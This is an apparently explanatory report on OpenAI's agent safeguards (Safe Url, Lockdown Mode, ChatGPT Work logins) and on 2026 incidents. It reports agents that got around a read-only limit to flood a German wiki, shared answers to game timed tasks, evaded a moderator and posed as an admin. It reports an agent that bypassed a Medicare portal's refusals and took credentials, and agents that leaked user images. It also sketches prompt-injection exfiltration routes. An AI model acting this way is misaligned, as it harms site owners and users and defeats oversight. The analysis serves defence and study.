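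Radware's experience four months later doesn't fit the card's description. In the longer *ShadowLeak* report, Radware's researchers say that some restrictions got in their way, but not consistently. They also say that OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but they observed no comparable limit on the pages deep research could open.

OpenAI may have relaxed its rule when it connected deep research to private accounts, because people want an assistant to follow the links in their emails and documents. Or the rule may have had a gap that OpenAI's testers missed. Or part of the protection may have depended on the model's judgement, which would explain why the restrictions were inconsistent, since ordinary software that blocks an address should block it every time.

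The limit on images relates to a similar leak that Johann Rehberger, the researcher who obtained Operator's instructions, reported to OpenAI in early 2023. An attacker could get ChatGPT to display an image from an outside server and include private data in the request for it. OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses that December (Willison, 2023, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). The company therefore knew well before deep research existed that fetching something from the web could leak data.

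The mailbox connection also made a leak more damaging. A user can decide not to paste an access key into a question, as in the system card's example, but connecting a mailbox gives the assistant access to years of messages, including ones the user has forgotten and ones that other people sent in confidence.

### OpenAI's check on addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a more precise rule, under which its assistants may open an address on their own if it is already in the company's index of public web addresses. OpenAI builds the index with a crawler, a program that moves from page to page across the web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in the index existed independently of the current conversation and is unlikely to contain that user's secrets.

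When an assistant tries to open an address, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the assistant can open it automatically. Otherwise, the software either directs the assistant to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but rejected this as insufficient because a trusted site can redirect visitors to another site. A short list would also produce many false alarms, which OpenAI worried would teach people to click through warnings without thinking. The experiment with Claude Code users gives some support to that worry.

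By March 2026, OpenAI was calling this protection Safe Url and said it covered searches as well as page visits in deep research. The company compared an assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the employer limits how much any one worker can refund. OpenAI likewise wants to limit the damage when an attacker misleads the model.

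Checking whether a web address is already public is much simpler than trying to recognise every malicious email. OpenAI says that filters placed between an assistant and the outside world usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

The check makes some research harder because it also stops harmless requests. A page of hotel prices for 9 and 10 March may have an address that includes those dates, and the crawler has probably never seen that address. A private link to a shared document would have the same problem. In both cases, the assistant has to find another source or ask the user.

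In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger points out that an assistant restricted to known addresses could still reveal a limited amount of information. He suggests making this harder by blocking repeated visits to the same address in one session. He adds that OpenAI's developers might not all know about the check or use it in every new feature.

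That last concern is practical, because many ChatGPT features can contact the outside world. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found another way for messages and uploaded files to leave ChatGPT unnoticed, and that OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026 with no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is a stricter, optional setting for people with especially sensitive data. It removes or restricts most of the ways ChatGPT can contact the web and other outside services. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls these limits "deterministic", meaning that ordinary software enforces them regardless of the model's output. An attacker who misleads the model therefore can't make it turn a removed tool back on.

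OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the restrictions:

| Feature | What Lockdown Mode blocks | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Live requests to websites | Current pages; searches use stored copies, which may be old or missing |
| Deep research | The whole feature | Long cited reports, including shopping research |
| Agent mode | The whole feature | Bookings, forms and other tasks on websites |
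| Images | Retrieving images from the web | Some pictures in answers; uploading and generating images still work |
| File downloads | Downloading files for analysis | Convenience, since the user has to find and upload the files |
| Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code | Network access for code written there | Small programs that need live data |
| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | Live access and changes that conflict with the protections | Some connected services, including ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents |

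Under the browsing restriction, ChatGPT reads copies of web pages that OpenAI stores on its own network. The owner of a page receives no request and so can't learn anything from one. The user can still ask about a company's history or an established medical treatment, but a question about today's hotel prices may get an old answer or none.

In principle, deep research could work from stored copies too. In Lockdown Mode, OpenAI turns it off completely, as it says it does with features when it can't strongly guarantee that data will be safe. It also turns off agent mode, although agent mode can act and deep research mostly reads. This is a considerable loss for a lawyer with confidential files, because deep research is good at writing long reports that combine such files with public sources.

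The lawyer could split the work, as a developer could split the hotel booking. Deep research would first report on public sources, and the lawyer would then turn on Lockdown Mode before uploading the private files. But the deep research report couldn't take account of anything in those files.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop private data from leaving, which is the last stage of a theft. OpenAI acknowledges that the setting doesn't prevent prompt injection. A stored web page or uploaded file can still contain instructions that make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

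### Who can use it

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026, three days after the revision that extended deep research's connections to apps. It was initially available in ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the versions for healthcare and teachers. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it.

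On 4 June, OpenAI began making Lockdown Mode available to personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, lists the personal plans as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Users of these accounts can turn the setting on themselves, while administrators control it in larger organisations.

Administrators also have to decide which apps to allow, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in managed workspaces. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, though it can still bring in private material for an attacker to target. Changing something through an app is more dangerous if an outsider might see the change. For example, adding a note to a private calendar reveals less than adding one to an event that people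 outside the company can view. OpenAI recommends against using any untrusted apps in this mode.

This flexibility lets a company keep the apps it needs for work, but the protection then depends on the administrator's choices. A company could turn on Lockdown Mode for its executives and still allow an app that shares information with outsiders.

Personal users can similarly turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is useful when someone needs a live web page for a harmless question, but risky in a conversation that already contains private documents, which is where they may most want an up-to-date source. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so someone who uses both products has to manage that separately.

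Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it restricts outgoing data without relying on another AI model that an attacker could also mislead. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, instead described it as a worthwhile tradeoff for people who face unusual risks because of who they are or what they work on.

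These two views are compatible. The default settings include the check on addresses, which should stop many leaks, and most people are less attractive targets than a company's executives. But OpenAI concedes that existing safeguards don't fully address the risks of some network features. When it announced Lockdown Mode, it also began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on a few such features, and said it would remove the label from each one once protections had improved enough.

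OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop every leak. It warns that data may still leak through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques. By November 2026, Check Point had disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI patched the flaw on 18 September, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*.

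## Research tasks that became unauthorised actions in 2026

ShadowLeak required an attacker to put instructions in an email. In 2026, OpenAI's agents changed outside websites without such instructions while researching ordinary questions. Agents filled a German programming wiki with messages to one another, and an agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal. Both incidents happened during OpenAI's internal work, shortly before the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in cybersecurity tests.

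### The German wiki

DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). AI agents began posting there in May 2026 and made more than 15,000 edits within weeks. Researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. With Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they used the site's edit history to recover pages that had since disappeared.

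*OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, says the agents had to find information on the web in several rounds, with far less time from the second round on. Some agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that knew a question in advance could look for the answer early or copy it, and the agents used the wiki to tell one another which questions might come next. They also left links, earlier results and advice there.

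The agents had web access mainly for reading, according to *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz. But DSEWiki ran on old software that accepted edits in a way the agents' restrictions did not block.

According to Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, agents made test edits on the practice page of a different wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents returned in much greater numbers on 16 June, making about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June, they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".

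The agents wrote new posts faster than the administrator could delete them. According to dpa-AFX, they also searched the site for weaknesses and, in some entries, posed as an administrator by using an account with an almost identical name.

The researchers had good but indirect evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half the usernames seemed to refer to the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. But anyone can choose a username or rent a server from Azure. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks.

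OpenAI did not confirm details such as the false administrator account, so those still depend on the researchers' reading of the posts. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the episode a hacking attempt, but OpenAI rejected that description, citing its own analysis. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI classes the case as misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their developers' intentions, and distinguishes it from the security incident at Hugging Face.

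Other investigators soon found more sites. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays a Reuters report that six groups had traced the agents to more than ten previously undisclosed websites, including wikis and text-storage services. Reuters said this was not hacking but showed that the agents had got around a restriction on posting. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count.

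The evidence for these further sites is weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could usually read what an agent had written but couldn't tell which company was running it.

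### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a portal where researchers can get aggregate Medicare statistics, which describe groups rather than individual patients. In June 2026, OpenAI asked a model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI says the model should have answered from published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

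The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing government documents, reports that the agent then turned to the Medicare portal. This was between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in California.

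Australia's Medicare web portal refused some of an OpenAI agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says the agent ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

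Albanese said the portal's data was not sensitive but called the intrusion "obviously unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI took 83 days to notify anyone in Australia:

| Date in Australia | Event |
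|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm that the weakness exists |
| 24 September | News of Albanese's announcement in New York reaches Australia |
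| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology and a fuller account |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

At the hearing, Kwon said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. He also admitted that OpenAI should have responded better.

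By the time OpenAI sent its email, it had known about the incident for about four weeks. The documents released in November show that part of the delay was on the Australian side. The Prime Minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, argues that OpenAI's late disclosure was more serious than the hack. The argument is persuasive because the portal's weakness presumably remained open to anyone else who found it.

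OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This matters because credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can give their holder entry to other systems. In the email, OpenAI also described the written material as one small test file and said there was no sign that the agent had kept access.

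The picture of three other Australian agencies changed in a similar way. Marles said at first that OpenAI's contacts with them appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI's later statement gives more detail:

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed in separate attempts to bypass access controls.
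- At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. It is unclear whether the agency meant that information to be accessible.
- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool, which returned some technical settings and logs but no individual crime records.

### Training, evaluation or research

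Accounts differ on what OpenAI was doing when the agent entered the Medicare portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities, while Albanese spoke only of an agent researching medical spending. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says it happened "during internal training and evaluation". That is the best available description, but it does not specify whether this run was part of training or evaluation.

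What the incident shows depends on whether it happened during training or evaluation. In a training run, a correct answer obtained by breaking in could have earned a good score and made the model more likely to break in again. An evaluation measures a model without adjusting it, so a break-in there would reflect what the model had learned in earlier training.

Either way, the work was research. OpenAI says it gives its models questions on many subjects to make them better at finding and interpreting public information for users. The Medicare question was an ordinary example, one a health journalist might ask deep research.

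### Images that left OpenAI's systems

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also sent out material from its own systems. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting 53 "instances" in which agents posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the address to find an image. The figure of 53, which news outlets repeated, comes from OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

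The images came from ChatGPT users whose settings allowed OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI removes account details, names and contact information before it uses such data, and says it therefore cannot trace the images to their owners or notify them. Removing these details gives the owners some protection, but a photograph can identify a person without a name. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*.

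OpenAI has removed most of the images with help from the hosting companies. It says the uploads happened before it added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). OpenAI has not explained what the agents were trying to do. They might have uploaded the images so that online tools could analyse them, but this is only a guess.

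By the time of this disclosure, in the same period as its September pause in training, OpenAI had warned dozens of outside organisations that its models might have got past their security, interrupted a service or damaged a website. Some of the websites belong to governments, universities and other public bodies. OpenAI says this is because models doing research go to authoritative sources. It added that a notification does not necessarily mean there was a significant security incident.

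### A reward, an obstacle and a capable tool

In both the wiki and Medicare cases, OpenAI wanted an answer, something made the answer hard to get, and the agent had a tool that could do more than fetch a published page. The obstacle was the shortened time limit for the wiki agents and the portal's refusals for the Medicare agent. The image uploads show that agents could send data out, but too little is known about the tasks to say whether the uploads fit the same pattern.

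OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security failure but later came to see it as one of many cases in which its models had turned to methods their developers did not intend when a task was hard, according to Mills's *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (2026). OpenAI's investigation also found signs that training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

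A small calculation shows how a reward for answers could have this effect. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that stays within the rules succeeds with probability p, and one that also breaks them succeeds with the higher probability q. If the developer detects a violation with probability d and then deducts a penalty C, breaking the rules gives a better average score whenever

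q − p > d × C.

If a hard question has p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, and the developer notices one violation in 100, the penalty must exceed 50 for following the rules to be the better choice. If the developer never notices violations, no penalty is large enough.

OpenAI has not published how it scored these tasks, so the numbers are only an illustration. But the company recorded the Medicare intrusion in a retrospective review almost two months after it happened. If this run was part of training, the intrusion therefore probably did not lower the agent's score at the time.

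The wiki case is harder to explain this way, because leaving a tip about the next question helps whichever agent reads it but uses up the writer's own limited time. The agent that wrote the tip may have expected to need it in a later round, or may have treated the other agents as part of the same effort. The published accounts don't establish the reason.

### How the read-only limit failed

The wiki agents posted despite a restriction on posting. WebGPT's developers had warned of such edits in 2021 and protected against them mainly by giving the model very few commands. By 2026, OpenAI's agents had much more capable tools, and a restriction on such tools has to cover everything they can do.

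Whether a read-only rule prevents changes to a website depends partly on the website. The agent's software controls which requests it sends, but not how the site handles them. If an old wiki changes a page in response to a request the rule allows, the agent has written to the site even though its own software classed the action as reading.

The wiki case shows that code enforces only the rule its developer wrote, which is compatible with Josh Tobin's advice to put firm rules into ordinary code. A restriction with a gap can make matters worse during training. It blocks the obvious ways of posting, so only attempts that use the gap succeed, and a reward for success then favours those attempts.

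A stronger option is to let agents read stored copies of web pages, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode, so that no request reaches the original site. Agents would lose access to current information and interactive databases, which is a real drawback for a system meant to research the live web. But many training questions would work just as well with last month's statistics, and stored pages would make the results easier to compare.

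Keeping the agents logged out would not have helped. The Medicare agent got in without a private account or password, according to OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Rules about signed-in sessions protect a user's accounts, but they do not protect the owner of a website the agent visits without signing in.

### Why this was not prompt injection

Nobody has reported that an outsider planted instructions for the agents in the wiki or Medicare cases. OpenAI supplied the question, and the agents chose how to pursue it.

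This limits what safeguards against prompt injection can do. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help when there are none, and a filter for malicious text would not have flagged a question about skin medicines. Willison's three conditions for data theft don't cover the wiki case either, since the agents needed no private data to fill the site with posts. This supports his objection to the "safe" label in Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two.

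But the two problems can overlap. Agents left advice on a public wiki, and other agents read it and acted on it. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it worked, according to volny.centrum.cz. Anyone could edit the wiki, so an outsider could have added instructions to pages the agents already treated as useful.

Confirmations are more relevant, because they cover an agent's actions whatever its reasons. A user would probably refuse if an agent asked for permission to break into a government server. But the safeguard depends on the agent stopping to ask, and an internal run with thousands of agents usually has no user to ask.

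### From internal agents to public assistants

OpenAI says that the Medicare model was an experimental model the company never intended to release, and that it ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products. This case therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT breaks into websites when asked for statistics.

Some of the public safeguards address the same behaviour. For example, OpenAI's check that a web address is already public might well have blocked the unusual requests in the Medicare case. But OpenAI has not published a test of this, and it designed the check to prevent leaks of private data, not to protect other people's servers.

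There are also reasons to expect public models to share some of this tendency. OpenAI chose the research questions to resemble those of its users, and it trains its public models by similar methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, was involved in the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI says that the models there ran under reduced safeguards and that an internal-only model was the main cause. Safeguards can stop an action without removing a model's tendency to attempt it.

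Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, which says it uncovered details of the Australian breach, argues that a similar leak could happen in ordinary business use. He told Mills it was "certainly plausible" that an agent with access to sensitive information could reveal some of it while carrying out a user's instruction. OpenAI reassured businesses that it excludes their data from training by default. That addresses a worry about the 53 image uploads but not Stosz's, since an agent working for a company may have access to the company's files whether or not OpenAI trains on them.

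Other companies' systems do little to settle the question. The Straits Times mentions that Google's consumer model Gemini had hacked several systems, but does not say whether it was working for ordinary users at the time. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, which raises the same doubt about reduced safeguards as OpenAI's cases.

The published numbers are also not enough to calculate a useful rate. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the documents Information Age examined. Even if it had found 100 harmful runs among one billion, the resulting rate of one in ten million would be hard to interpret, because the review was still going on in late September, a single incident such as DSEWiki can involve many runs, and most runs may never have met a serious obstacle. Users need to know how often an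 agent oversteps after a website refuses it, and that rate could be far higher.

Researchers could measure that rate without endangering a real site by building a copy of a statistics portal, placing the answer to a research question behind a block, and giving the task to a public assistant with its usual safeguards. Running the same model again without those safeguards would show how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the software around it. The grader would have to inspect the portal as well as the answer, because a correct figure for medicine spending looks the same however the agent obtained it.

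## From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. By early September 2026, it had posted a notice at the top of the agent's help page that the product was no longer available. The notice gave no withdrawal date, and the rest of the page still explained how to start the agent. OpenAI directed users to ChatGPT Work, which it had launched on 9 July 2026.

### How many people used ChatGPT agent

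The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, citing the technology news site The Information, says the agent had four million weekly paying users at its launch peak, about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million subscribers at the time. Within months it had fewer than one million. Some subscribers couldn't work out what to use it for, and others didn't know it existed. The agent also had problems with speed, reliability and security.

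A launch peak includes many people who try a new product once, so some decline was likely. The figures also don't show how much each problem contributed. Slowness, for example, can't explain why people who never noticed the agent didn't use it. OpenAI limited Plus subscribers to 40 agent requests a month, or about nine a week. The limit may have discouraged them from using the agent for small errands, but it doesn't explain why so few used it even once a week.

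The Decoder's writer blamed the name as well. ChatGPT could already search the web and run code without agent mode, and OpenAI had also called deep research an agent. ChatGPT agent differed mainly in having a virtual browser, which the name didn't reflect.

OpenAI had combined deep research and Operator into ChatGPT agent partly because people sent requests to the wrong one. But deep research remained a separate option for as long as the agent was available, so users still had to choose between two products that both researched the web.

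### One general agent or several specialised ones

The Decoder reported that about six months after the launch, OpenAI was turning to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. The argument for these agents is that their purpose is clear to users, and that developers can make them more reliable because they need fewer features. The Decoder called the change an admission that AI models don't yet generalise well.

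The loss of users supports the argument about clarity better than the argument about reliability. Operator's trials give some support to the reliability argument, because the errors clustered on particular websites and controls, which a specialised agent can avoid. But Shopping Research, which The Decoder describes as essentially deep research tuned for product searches, is also easier to make reliable because it ends with a recommendation and doesn't have to complete a checkout.

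The argument for a general agent is that real requests often need more than one product. A user who wants the cheapest refundable hotel near a clinic needs research, a calendar and a booking, and no company can build a separate agent for every such combination. ChatGPT agent's *BearCubs* results give this argument some support, although a better model may explain much of them. A fair test would give the same model to a general agent and a specialised one, and compare them on the same tasks.

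On 10 August 2026, OpenAI added restaurant reservations to ordinary ChatGPT conversations through the booking services OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, so ChatGPT doesn't have to navigate a restaurant's website. The user gives a time and party size, then chooses from the available tables. The feature is available on every plan but not in ChatGPT Work, which is otherwise at least as general as the agent it replaced.

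### What ChatGPT Work does, and the end of Atlas

ChatGPT Work researches a subject, uses connected apps and files, and produces finished documents, spreadsheets or presentations. The user can redirect it as it works and approve important actions. It can also repeat a task on a schedule or start one when something changes. On the web and on phones, OpenAI offers it only on plans above the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

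On the day it launched Work, OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, the browser it had released in October 2025. Atlas stopped working on 9 August. OpenAI said it was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. According to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026), a Czech report, OpenAI didn't want people to keep using a discontinued browser that might no longer receive security updates. This security concern explains why OpenAI switched off existing copies, but not why it gave up on a separate browser.

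Users now have three ways to let ChatGPT work on websites:

- The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can continue after the user has switched off their own.
- The desktop app has a built-in browser, in which the user can watch and annotate the pages.
- An extension works inside Chrome and several similar browsers, using the tabs the user already has open.

On 31 August, the built-in browser also gained support for WebMCP, a technique that lets a website offer the agent its own commands. A travel site, for instance, could offer a command that takes two dates, so the agent wouldn't need to click through the kind of pop-up calendar that ChatGPT agent had struggled with. This works only on sites whose owners have added such commands.

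### From public pages to signed-in accounts

OpenAI at first gave the cloud browser less access than it had given Operator. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser worked only on public pages and could not accept a password, sign in to a site or complete a payment. If a task required one of these, it stopped.

Even so, the browser could still fill in public forms, for example to ask businesses for quotes, and use a website together with information from a connected app. One of OpenAI's suggested tasks was to track a package using details from the user's email. The agent could therefore read strangers' pages, access private data and send information out, which are the three conditions Willison identified for data theft. The July limits reduced what an attacker could reach, but this still included the user's inbox.

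OpenAI then widened the access in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July | The cloud browser works on public pages, without sign-in or payment |
| 25 August | Plus and Pro users can let it use websites that require a login |
| 9 September | Deep research becomes available inside Work |
| 15 October | Work can act in the tabs of the user's own Chrome browser |

The August change allowed tasks such as booking an appointment at a driving licence office or checking the price of an X-ray on an insurer's website. In the later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company explains how a login works:

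1. The agent reaches a sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the request, and the place where the user's information will go, for signs of phishing, which is an attempt to obtain a password by deception.
3. The user can review the site's address and a preview of the form, then enters a username and password in a secure form. Some sites also ask for a security code.
4. The form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser. The model doing the task doesn't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
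5. The agent continues in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data.

The September change made deep research available inside Work, the general agent. A user can type "@Deep Research" in Work and ask for a presentation or spreadsheet instead of a report. These requests count towards the user's Work allowance, while deep research in ordinary chats keeps its separate limits. Deep research is still a separate option, unlike Operator and ChatGPT agent.

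### What a hidden password protects

If the model never receives a password, planted instructions can't make it output the password, and the password doesn't end up in a screenshot or the conversation history. This is especially useful when the user has the same password on several sites.

Hiding the password does much less to protect the account while the session is open. Suppose a user signs in to an insurer's website to compare X-ray prices. A week later, the user asks for a restaurant recommendation, and the agent reads a planted comment with instructions to open the insurer's site and copy the user's medical claims. The agent doesn't need the password because the user is still signed in. Operator and ChatGPT agent had the same weakness.

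OpenAI's confirmations might not stop the agent from reading the claims, because opening a page doesn't usually count as a consequential action. Another setting makes it harder for the agent to send the claims to the attacker. By default, the agent asks the user before it opens a new website, so a request to visit the attacker's site would at least appear on the screen. Users can instead let ChatGPT check each address and ask only when one seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. They can also allow or block individual sites, but if they have already allowed one where anyone can post, such as a review site, the agent could post the claims there without opening a new site.

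Scheduled tasks give an attacker another advantage. Since 25 August, Plus and Pro users have been able to set Work to start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives. In Radware's ShadowLeak attack, the planted email had no effect until the user asked for research, but with this feature, the email's arrival can start the agent. Work still pauses for actions that need approval, but the user may not be there when it starts reading.

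### Whether the old split returned as permissions

In early 2025, ChatGPT's research and website-operating agents had different tools. Deep research couldn't press a button on a booking site, even with the user's permission. In Work, one agent can do both, and what OpenAI and the user permit determines how much it can do beyond research.

The Chrome extension is the clearest example of the difference between ordinary chat and Work. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (2026), a user in a chat can ask ChatGPT to compare couches in three open tabs by price, size and return policy. Only Work lets the assistant act on the pages as well, by sending messages and filling in forms. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* adds that Work can act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail, if it has the right permissions.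 Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent features.

OpenAI itself distinguishes its products by the size of the task, recommending Chat for quick questions and Work for completing whole tasks. It retired Atlas to bring features together. It described the July limits on the cloud browser as applying "at launch", and lifted the limit on logins within seven weeks. That looks more like a gradual release than a decision to keep research and action apart.

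The permissions interpretation doesn't fit some of the features either, since Chat can help book a restaurant and Work includes deep research. It fits the safeguards better than the products. The important boundaries in the cloud browser are now the sign-in form, the request to open a new site and the confirmation before a consequential action.

Permissions are more flexible than separate tools, because a user can let the agent use a utility company's site and keep it out of a bank's. But they also make it easier for a user to grant access by mistake. A user of deep research in February 2025 could not have bought the wrong thing by approving a request too quickly. In the Claude Code experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command, which is a reason to worry about safeguards that depend on the user's approval.

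### Rival agents from Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity combines research and action in its browser, Comet. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of how Comet's assistant works on Amazon. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. This closely resembles Operator's loop, except that the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant can also log in to shopping accounts and place orders.

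The Russian trade site Sostav reports in *Perplexity обвинили в сборе истории просмотров пользователей браузера Comet* that Perplexity has since launched agents that plan and coordinate longer projects, then present the results for checking. That order works for a report, but a purchase needs to be checked before the agent pays.

The Sostav article is mainly about a lawsuit in which two Californians allege that Comet sent Perplexity the address of every page they visited, even when they weren't using the assistant. No court has ruled on the claim, and Perplexity says it will respond in court. If the claim is true, using Comet only for reading would not keep a user's browsing private from Perplexity.

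Muse, the agent Meta announced in September 2026, handles passwords somewhat differently from ChatGPT Work. OpenAI says that ChatGPT keeps the session but not the password. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Whatever the user shares goes into secure storage, and the agent can use it without seeing it. Amazon complains that Muse appears to capture and store its customers' login details. Meta's and Amazon's statements could both be accurate, because a system can store a password without showing it to the model.

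Google offers a comparable feature, called auto browse, through Gemini in Chrome. SMARTmania likens it to the way ChatGPT Work controls a user's tabs.

### How websites recognise an agent

A website may refuse the agent even when the user has given it permission. OpenAI acknowledges that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may still block the cloud browser, and that each site makes the final decision.

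To make that decision, the site has to identify the visitor. Any program can claim to be ChatGPT, so OpenAI attaches a digital signature to the cloud browser's requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the method, Web Bot Auth, which uses a pair of related long numbers called keys. OpenAI keeps one secret and publishes the other.

1. The cloud browser signs its request with the secret key and names chatgpt.com as the sender.
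2. The website's security software fetches the public key from OpenAI.
3. The software uses that key to check the signature. Only someone with the secret key could have produced a valid one.
4. The website allows or blocks the request according to its owner's rules.

Several companies that host or protect websites, including Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel, check these signatures automatically. Sites hosted by Vercel need no further setup to let the agent in, while customers of the other three can add a rule to allow it. All four still list the cloud browser under the names of the products it replaced, so an administrator on Cloudflare has to search for "ChatGPT Operator".

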